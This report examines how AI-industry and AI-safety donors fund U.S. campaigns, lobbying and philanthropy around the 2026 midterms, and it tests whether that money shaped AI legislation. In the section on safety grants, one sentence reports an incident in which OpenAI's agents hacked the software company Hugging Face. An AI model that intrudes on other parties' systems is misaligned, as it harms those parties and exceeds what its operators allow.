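# The influence of concentrated technology wealth on AI legislation and regulation

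## Who gives, through which channels, and what they want

In 2025 and 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) companies, their investors and executives, and people who fear what the technology may do put well over $150 million into campaign committees and advocacy groups ahead of the November 2026 U.S. midterm elections. Congress had not passed a general AI law by then, but several states had passed their own. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, for example, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. The donors disagree largely over whether such state laws should survive.

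The industry side wants light rules and a single federal standard that would preempt, or override, state law on the same subject. The safety side wants binding rules on the most advanced AI systems. These labels describe what donors ask for, not what business they are in. The largest known donor on the safety side, Anthropic, is itself one of the leading AI developers. Determining whether either side's money changes what legislatures and agencies do is harder than measuring how much money there is, and it first requires knowing how money can lawfully reach politics.

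### The legal channels

American law treats giving money to a politician differently from spending money to support one. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld caps on contributions to candidates because a large gift may buy a favour or appear to. It struck down caps on spending, which it regarded as a form of speech. For the 2026 elections, an individual could give a federal candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Companies may not give federal candidates money from their own funds, but they may set up a political action committee (PAC) and invite employees to contribute to it. Anthropic set up its own, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. Employee contributions are legally capped at $5,000 per person per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

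These capped contributions are small compared with the sums described below. Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, tracks campaign finance reports filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). In October, its tracker showed about $360,000 from Anthropic's staff to AnthroPAC, and dozens of gifts of exactly $7,000 to candidates such as Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

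Two rulings in 2010 opened a much larger channel for political money. *Citizens United v. FEC* allowed corporations and unions to spend unlimited amounts urging a vote for or against a candidate, as long as they do not coordinate with any campaign. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if this independent spending does not corrupt, neither do contributions to groups that do nothing else, so the government may not cap them. These rulings led to the super PAC, which may raise unlimited sums from people and companies to spend on elections, but may not give to candidates and must disclose its donors to the FEC. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* puts corporate election spending since *Citizens United* at $1.58 billion, nearly a third of it in the 2026 cycle.

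A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that may campaign as long as campaigning is not its main activity. It generally does not have to name its donors. It may also give to a super PAC, whose filing then names the non-profit but not the non-profit's donors. In a single quarter of 2026, Public First Action, the central non-profit on the safety side, gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC that backs Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The industry side also has a 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI. Donors to such groups can generally stay anonymous, although the Supreme Court majority in *Citizens United* assumed, as the reform group Issue One points out, that disclosure rules would let citizens know who was funding the advertisements they saw.

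Companies can spend unlimited amounts on lobbying, and they file regular reports of what they spend. Lobbying also continues between elections, when campaign advertising stops. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to an Issue One figure cited in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times what it spent a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million.

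Philanthropic grants influence legislation less directly. A charity may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only to a limited extent, but it may fund research, fellowships and advocacy groups that supply lawmakers with ideas and people. The best-known such funder on the safety side is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes it as having close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

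State law governs elections to state legislatures, and committees that work only in those elections report to state agencies. Their money does not appear in FEC data, however large the amount, and this affects the figures below.

### The industry side

Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, launched in August 2025 on the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favoured unwelcome regulation and rewarding allies in both parties. Leading the Future therefore passes money to one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Late in the campaign it added Building the Future, for candidates who support data centres.

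Very few people fund this network. Leading the Future had reported receipts of $75.1 million by early December 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on FEC filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, in equal instalments in August 2025 and February 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. These four people gave nearly all of the total. The tracker also lists $50 million from a venture capital firm and $25 million from an AI company, but these are the same gifts grouped by the donor's business. The filings list the Brockmans, not OpenAI, as the donors.

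The lead committee received almost no large donations after February. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that he had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to go ahead. Curi attributes the change partly to a revolt inside the company. Leading the Future has announced a much higher total, more than $140 million by April 2026 according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, but that figure includes affiliated groups, some of which do not name their donors.

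Meta, the owner of Facebook, has separately put $65 million into super PACs for state candidates friendly to the technology industry, according to a February Politico report cited in Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026). An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), divides the sum into $45 million for a committee called American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for one in California. These figures are less reliable than those for Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans because most of the money is outside the FEC's reach.

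### The safety side

Public First began some months after Leading the Future, with the stated aim of countering it. Former Representative Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, runs its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and former Representative Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, runs its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. A third super PAC, also named Public First, works with both parties. The non-profit Public First Action oversees all three.

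Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has given Public First Action $40 million in two equal gifts, in February and July 2026. Anthropic announced the gifts itself; no FEC filing would have required it to disclose them. Anthropic (2026) states that both gifts were for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate. Newspapers first reported, incorrectly, that the February gift would fund the super PACs, and Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* corrected the error. The restriction is real, but a non-profit with $40 million for educational work can more easily spend other donors' money on elections.

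Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million directly to the super PAC Public First in May 2026, and five colleagues gave it about $2.15 million more in June, according to the filings in Citation Needed's *Public First*. Public First Action says it had raised a total of $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so most of the money came from donors the group has not named.

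Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together also want stricter regulation, but they come from a different part of politics. Guardrails Alliance started in June 2026 with $5 million from technology workers and unions (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). By October, its super PAC and 501(c)(4) group had raised a combined $11.7 million, according to Curi. Tomorrow Together draws on Democratic party donors and is led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, classes both groups as populists, who are more concerned about who controls AI than about the technology itself.

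The safety side therefore includes many donors with motives other than the belief that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, comes closer to giving for that reason. He told Curi that he has given to both Democrats and Republicans if they seem open to taking AI risks seriously, so he too is a single-issue donor.

| Donor | Recipient | Sum received | Basis |
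|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million | FEC filings, via Citation Needed |
| Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | FEC filings, via Citation Needed |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million together | FEC filings, via Citation Needed |
| Meta | State-level committees | $65 million | Press report, via Public Citizen |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Company announcement |
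| Dario Amodei | Public First (super PAC) | $1 million | FEC filings, via Citation Needed |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First (super PAC) | $2.15 million | FEC filings, via Citation Needed |
| Technology workers, unions and others | Guardrails Alliance | $11.7 million | Figures in Curi |

Anthropic is both a company that AI laws would regulate and the main known funder of the campaign for stricter ones, so the totals depend a good deal on how it is classified. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic together with OpenAI's leaders and investors and reports more than $180 million in gifts from the AI industry. The $48 million of safety spending that Curi reports, however, includes gifts from researchers such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works at OpenAI. One can reasonably group gifts by the source of the wealth, as in the first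 total, or by their purpose, as in the second total and in this report.

### What each side asks of lawmakers

Leading the Future says its mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI ..." or slow the spread of AI's benefits. In a statement in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026), it calls on Congress to pass "a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI" and promises jobs, victory over China and protection for children and other users, but it does not say what the framework would require of AI companies. The network has been clearer about wanting to remove state rules. One of its early advertisements against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", and Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes Build American AI's purpose as promoting federal, not state, regulation.

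Public First Action says its mission is to teach the public about AI and promote "an AI Policy agenda supporting safeguards", a phrase Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* quotes from the group's website. It opposes federal efforts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", which leaves room for a federal law that preempts state laws if that law is strong enough. Its disagreement with Leading the Future is therefore less about whether there should be a national standard than about what the standard must contain before it overrides state laws.

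Anthropic's proposals are more specific than either network's. It supports the transparency laws that several states have passed but now calls transparency alone "insufficient". It wants governments to verify companies' safety claims, to impose civil penalties, and to "have a way to slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Developers of such models would have to test them, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips.

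Guardrails Alliance calls for strong safety rules and workers' rights, and also aims "to make AI money politically toxic". Tomorrow Together shares that second aim, according to Gage, and wants Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry.

All of these demands would affect somebody's business. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI and would gain if the companies it backs faced fewer rules. Citation Needed notes that critics of Anthropic suggest the company is pushing policies that would benefit its own business. Chip controls would hamper its Chinese competitors, but penalties and a power to block new models would apply to Anthropic too. Motives are hard to establish in either case, but one can ask whether a donor's money influenced the law without knowing why the donor gave it.

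### Telling influence from agreement

Political spending can precede a vote the donors wanted without causing it. In a hypothetical case, a state senator ran a software company for twenty years and has voted against every technology rule to come before her. An industry super PAC spends $200,000 to help re-elect her. The next spring she votes, as she would have without the money, against a bill that would require AI developers to undergo outside audits.

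Donors give to politicians who already agree with them, so a link between money and votes does not show that the money changed the votes. This selection problem can cause very large errors. Suppose that in a 100-seat legislature, 60 members will vote against an audit bill whatever happens, and the other 40 will vote for it. Donors give only to 50 of the 60 opponents. All 50 recipients vote no, compared with ten of the 50 members who received nothing, or 20 per cent. The gap between the two groups is 80 percentage points, although the money had no effect on the vote. The comparison measures the effect of the money plus any difference that already existed between the groups, and voting records alone are not enough to separate the two.

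Donors on both sides are open about choosing candidates for their positions on AI. Leading the Future says that it evaluates and supports candidates "based on their commitment" to a national framework. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) group backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda before deciding whom to help. On the safety side, Bores was sponsoring the RAISE Act before Public First existed, so the millions the group later spent in his favour cannot be why he sponsored it.

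It does not follow that money is powerless. It may decide which of two candidates with fixed opinions takes the seat, or it may frighten a third politician who is only watching. In both cases policy could shift without any recipient changing a vote. A useful test should therefore look at the result of a whole policy fight as well as at the conduct of the people who received money. The test for the fights over AI law has three parts:

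1. Did the outcome move toward the donor's stated position?
2. Did it move after the money arrived?
3. Does something else explain the move as well or better?

Whether policy moved toward a donor's position means little unless that position is specific enough that a law could fail to meet it. Almost any federal AI statute could count as a "national regulatory framework", and almost any rule could count as a "safeguard". A fairer test is whether Leading the Future gets light federal rules that override state law, and whether Anthropic gets independent evaluation, penalties and a power to block dangerous models.

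The Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman gifts began in August 2025 and Anthropic's in February 2026. These gifts cannot have influenced laws passed before they began, though lobbying and grants, which go back further, may have. Politicians can also react to the threat of spending before any money is spent, so where a group has announced its plans publicly, its possible influence should be dated from the announcement.

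Most claims of influence will be hard to prove because factors other than money can explain the outcome. Voters have their own opinions, and Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area. Governors' ambitions, parties' electoral fortunes and other lobbies can also affect outcomes. If one of these explains an outcome as well as the money does, influence remains unproven, whether the donor is Andreessen or Anthropic. A donor who loses may still have had an effect, since the loss might have been worse without the money, and the three questions cannot rule that out.

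## The case that industry money weakens AI law

Two watchdog groups, Campaign Legal Center and Public Citizen, make the fullest case that money from AI companies keeps AI law weak. Campaign Legal Center argues that a super PAC's spending can decide who runs a viable campaign, who wins a close race, and whether the winner later supports a bill the donors oppose. It says corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for" and that their preferences drown out those of voters who worry about jobs, privacy or data centres.

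In *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, Public Citizen's research director Claypool (2026) uses the title's term for committees that put one industry's interests above either party and intervene in both parties' primaries. He cites Leading the Future's stated aim of "identifying, maintaining, and growing pro-AI candidates". By his count, corporations had reported spending $517 million on the 2026 federal elections by June. Cryptocurrency firms accounted for $189 million of this, and technology and AI firms for $60 million, most of it from Andreessen Horowitz.

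### Why a few companies can outspend the public

The economist Mancur Olson described the mechanism behind this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A law helps or harms everyone it covers, whether or not they worked to pass or block it, so each person has a reason to leave that work to others. In a small group with a lot at stake, one member may gain enough to justify paying for the whole effort alone, but hardly anyone pays in a very large group where each member has little at stake.

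Suppose weak AI rules are worth $1 billion to five companies, or $200 million each, and cost the American public $3.4 billion, or about $10 a person. A company that spends $25 million on politics can expect to profit if the spending raises the chance of weak rules by more than 12.5 percentage points. A citizen who gives $20 to support strong rules loses money even if the gift guarantees them. Each company therefore has a stronger financial reason to spend than any citizen does, even though the public as a whole has more than three times as much at stake as the companies.

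The AI industry has far more at stake than it gives to politics. Campaign Legal Center values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and the $180 million it counts in AI political gifts is about 0.01 per cent of their combined worth. The giving also fits Olson's account, since four people supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's reported money. Lobbying is similarly lopsided. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) describes Public Citizen research which found that more than one in four federal lobbyists now work on AI, most of them for corporate interests.

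Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) also cites the lack of a federal law as evidence. It says that polls have shown for years that the public overwhelmingly wants AI regulation, and that Congress had still done nothing meaningful by early 2026. Industry money blocking legislation would explain this, but the parties also disagree about what a federal law should contain, which can be enough to stop a bill. Olson's argument makes industry influence plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

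Olson's theory also has trouble explaining the safety side's fundraising. If people who fear harm from AI are a large group with little reason to organise, Public First Action should not have been able to raise $80 million by June. It succeeded partly because the safety side has its own very large donors, such as Anthropic. Some people also give to causes that won't benefit them personally, and Olson's theory doesn't account for them.

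The companies are also less united than the argument implies. Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future, the network funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). OpenAI says that Brockman supports the network in a personal capacity and that no outside group speaks for the company. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes that this account is complete, because Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the network.

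Voters can punish a politician over an issue they already care about without being organised. Claypool himself told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Olson's mechanism should work best on technical provisions that few voters follow, such as reporting thresholds and penalties, and worst on data centres.

### Gifts to Trump and what followed

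Campaign Legal Center dates the industry's campaign from late 2024, when companies began giving to President-elect Trump's inaugural committee. It says these gifts brought clear "returns" in influence over policy, and that the industry then turned to Congress. Federal law sets no limit on inaugural donations. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* attributes $35 million of the record $239 million that Trump's committee raised to technology companies and executives, not counting cryptocurrency money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the companies Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that Google was then asking for permission to train AI models on copyrighted material.

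These gifts alone do not establish that the donors influenced policy. When a reporter asked about the technology executives at his inauguration, Trump replied, "They're not going to get anything from me. I don't need money". His denial does not settle the question either.

Public Citizen's largest total is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the money came from donors who had many reasons besides AI law to support Republicans. The group says Big Tech has spent at least $653 million to win favour with Trump and Republicans, including $545 million on elections. Elon Musk and the family of Jeffrey Yass, an investor in TikTok's owner ByteDance, gave $477 million of the election money.

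A specific decision that donors wanted is a better test of their influence. In September 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required AI companies to report regularly on their development of advanced models. The Trump administration withdrew it in December 2025. The news site The Lever listed gifts to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, alongside the withdrawal and summed up the sequence as "money in, regulations out" (Raw Story, *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard*, 2026).

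| Date | Donor | Gift to MAGA Inc. |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tools for Humanity, a company Altman co-founded | $5 million |
| March 2025 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $9 million |
| June 2025 | Elon Musk | $5 million |
| September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million |

The case meets the first two parts of the test, because policy moved the way the industry wanted after the money arrived, but it fails the third. The rule rested on an executive order by President Biden, which the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, eight months before the Brockmans' gift. After that, the rule had little chance of surviving, regardless of who gave to MAGA Inc.

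Money from the 2024 campaign is harder to rule out as a cause. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, gave $400,000 to super PACs backing Trump and hosted a fundraiser that brought in $12 million. Trump then made him the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, according to Public Citizen. The appointment gave a donor direct influence over AI policy. Trump may have chosen Sacks because of the money or because the two already agreed about regulation, and it is hard to tell which.

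The most direct evidence of influence concerns an executive order that Trump was preparing in May 2026. According to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on the executive branch, Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks reportedly persuaded him to abandon the order, and he later revived it with softer requirements. Even the original order's testing framework was voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), which also reports that Sacks had indicated a few days earlier that he would not oppose the order.

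If these reports are right, the three men changed a specific policy in a short time, but that doesn't show that their donations caused the change. Musk had spent about $290 million on the 2024 election, but Meta's inaugural gift was only $1 million, and the head of a company that size can probably reach a president without giving anything. The episode is good evidence that access matters but weak evidence that donors bought the access. The same is true of a call that Zuckerberg reportedly made to Trump about a proposed AI regulator (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*).

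Other decisions went against the donors. In June 2026, the administration proposed a system for vetting AI models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes the industry, which had "bet heavily" on Trump, as reeling. According to a Politico report cited in Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026), some executives who had backed Trump's deregulation agenda called the new approach worse than anything Biden had proposed. On the public record, large donations to Trump did not reliably lead to light regulation. The administration might have been stricter still without them, but nobody has shown this.

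### Whether to limit the money or match it

People who accept that industry money weakens AI law draw different conclusions. Reform groups want to limit all such money, whatever the donor's aims. Campaign Legal Center, which counts Anthropic as part of the industry, wants fuller disclosure, stricter rules to keep super PACs independent of candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires. The group's *Exposing President Trump's Pay-to-Play Administration* also calls for laws to stop wealthy interests from giving millions to inaugural and presidential library funds. Claypool supports a bill to abolish super PACs and a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*.

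Reformers object that a handful of very rich people and companies have far more say than everyone else over how government treats AI. This imbalance would exist even if the donors wanted good laws, so the objection applies to Anthropic as much as to Andreessen Horowitz. More transparency would not remove the problem. Move to Amend's *The New Political Kingmakers* argues that knowing who paid for an advertisement does not give voters equal power.

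Donors on the AI safety side conclude instead that somebody has to spend against the industry. Eth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, had earlier predicted that, unless something changed, the AI industry would gain the kind of political dominance cryptocurrency companies achieved through their super PAC. He thought Public First, which planned to spend $50 million to $100 million, was well placed to push back. A legislator who expects help against an industry-funded attack has less reason to give way. Guardrails Alliance made a similar case to voters, spending $250,000 on two videos about the AI billionaires trying to defeat Bores. Wimbish describes this as an attempt to counterbalance the industry.

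The argument for a counterweight only works if political money has an effect. A safety donor who makes it cannot also claim that Leading the Future's money buys influence while Public First's merely informs people. Equal spending by two groups of wealthy donors also would not give ordinary voters an equal say. The best defence of the counterweight is the practical one that if one side stops giving while the law stays the same, the other side's money goes unopposed. A donor can consistently hold that view and still support the limits reformers propose.

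Leading the Future also claims to be responding to someone else's influence. At its launch, its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, called the network "the counterforce" to people who would create a patchwork of regulation (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Fortune (2025) wrote that it would help counter the case for regulation made by well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Each network can therefore justify more spending by pointing to the other.

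Some reform campaigners are targeting only the industry side for now. End Citizens United, which is named for its goal, belongs to a coalition of more than 50 groups that asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, the coalition's campaign page, justifies this partly by the size of Leading the Future's network. Starting with the largest spender is reasonable, but a pledge that leaves out other AI donors does not apply the reformers' general principle.

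### The industry's defence

The industry side's main complaint is that state laws differ. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the argument that fifty sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) adds that start-ups often cannot afford the lawyers and staff that regulation requires, while large firms can. On this view, heavy regulation protects the biggest AI companies from competition.

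The argument that state AI laws burden small firms is stronger against some laws than others. California's and New York's AI safety laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties would mostly not apply to a start-up. State rules on chatbots or hiring software can apply to much smaller businesses, and a firm that sells in every state may have to track all of them.

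Fortune reports that Sacks believes the United States is in a potentially existential race with China to develop advanced AI, and that regulation would make it fall behind. Leading the Future's leaders likewise cited "national security" in a launch statement reproduced in AlbanyCEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). A politician who sincerely believes this argument has a reason to oppose strict rules without receiving any money, so anyone claiming that money influenced the politician must rule out this explanation too.

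Critics doubt that the Leading the Future network would accept any real regulation. Colin McGlynn, an AI policy adviser at the progressive group Demand Progress, told The American Prospect (2026) that the network supports the general idea of a national framework but opposes every specific proposal. Vlasto told CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that Leading the Future supports New York's RAISE Act. It did so only after Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that weakened the law's reporting requirements and reduced its penalties. McGlynn's claim is therefore too sweeping, although the example also suggests that the network prefers light regulation.

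The industry's last argument is that it has a right to take part in politics. Companies know their own technology, new laws can greatly affect their business, and American law lets them try to persuade voters and officials. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* quotes OpenAI as saying that its employees are likewise "free to participate in the political process in their personal capacities". The same freedom covers Amodei's gift to Public First and OpenAI researchers' donations to Guardrails Alliance. This argument answers the charge that the donors are acting illegitimately, but a donor can act within their rights and still get a weaker law than the public would have chosen.

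## The case that AI-risk donors have set the safety agenda

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks the money that distorts AI policy comes from the safety side. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Regulatory capture is when a private interest gets regulation to serve itself instead of the public. A month later he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025).

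Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that work on AI risk. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement want to prevent human extinction. The donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

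Marc Andreessen supplied the economic half of the argument in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed it from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that bans on selling alcohol served both the Baptists who believed in them and the bootleggers who profited when legal sellers closed. In Andreessen's version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists and the big AI companies are the bootleggers.

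The strongest form of the charge concerns where lawmakers get their information. Before 2023, few people outside a small circle of researchers and philanthropists treated human extinction as a problem for AI policy. By the end of that year, President Biden had signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and state laws on catastrophic risk followed. One foundation had funded advisers in Senate offices, think tanks whose experts testified to Congress, and the group that organised a public letter about extinction. A senator who checked her adviser's view against a think tank and the letter could have been relying on three sources backed by the same donor.

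Sacks and Andreessen claim that donors created the safety agenda and that companies profit from it. Either claim could be true without the other; for example, a company may profit from rules that the public wanted anyway.

### What the grants pay for

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, distributes. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new specialists. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

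The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, also covers other funders. Its figures are often estimates, and some grants appear twice because one funder gives to another. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because the bulletin counts a different set of grants.

| Funder | Main source of money | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
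| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Its own funds | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a much larger total. It says a network centred on Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion, according to a New York Post report quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. That figure is a useful measure of AI spending only if it excludes the network's spending on other causes, which is very large. Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz's foundation have promised $4.5 billion to global health programmes for 2026 to 2028, according to Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional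 Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026).

The biggest AI grants go to research. Coefficient Giving's largest ever, $160 million, went to setting up Resolution, an organisation to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some research grantees also supply the facts that policy depends on. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. Redwood Research, which is to get more than $70 million over two, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face.

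Donors have started paying for journalism too. The Tarbell Center places reporters at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg and The Guardian for up to two years and funds their salaries, according to Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account. In October 2026, Tani reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement was funding coverage of AI. The figure in Dossier's title is what donors paid per article, and it doesn't show whether editors would have run different stories without the money.

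### The Horizon fellows

Politico documented the policy side of this funding in an October 2023 article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, pays the salaries of technology specialists who work in government and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Horizon fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main allies on AI legislation. Others worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, for two congressional committees, and in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

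These placements are documented. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that the fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation", and photographs show two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. Their effect on the law is only inferred, since the reporters did not identify a provision that a fellow wrote or a senator who changed position after a fellow arrived. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on his plan to require licences for advanced AI. Young's fellow dealt mostly with biotechnology, and the one at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a semiconductor law.

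Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and does not direct fellows to particular offices. A 2022 document weakens this reply a little, because in it Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also promised ideological diversity.

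Horizon's defenders can also point out that other organizations do the same. The American Association for the Advancement of Science funds congressional fellows. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of a White House science official. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. These precedents show that Open Philanthropy's funding was not unusual, but they do not show that the practice is harmless, and critics who object to one donor's fellows ought to object to the other's.

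Politico's Horizon article linked the network most closely to a licensing proposal, which Congress never enacted. The fellowships gave the network a presence in the right offices but did not produce the federal law that critics feared. They may still have affected how senators understood the subject.

### RAND and the Biden order

The evidence is better for RAND, a large research institute that advises the government. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. President Biden signed his executive order on AI that October. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the order, particularly for the section that set reporting requirements for AI developers.

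That account comes from a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, sent the letter and was hostile to the order, which he regarded as a plan to control speech. According to Cruz, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped with the order, although a RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also noted that the order contained all six policies that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, had recommended to Congress the month before.

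RAND's help with the text is well established, and only its extent is in dispute. That help does not by itself show that Open Philanthropy's money put those ideas into the order. On 19 April 2023, the month of the first grant, Alstott was already circulating a detailed licensing proposal, which he said about 40 congressional staff had seen. He and Matheny had both worked in Biden's White House, so officials there had reason to consult them with or without a grant. RAND says its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. The money may have helped by paying for more staff and more hours, but it probably did not change what the two men believed.

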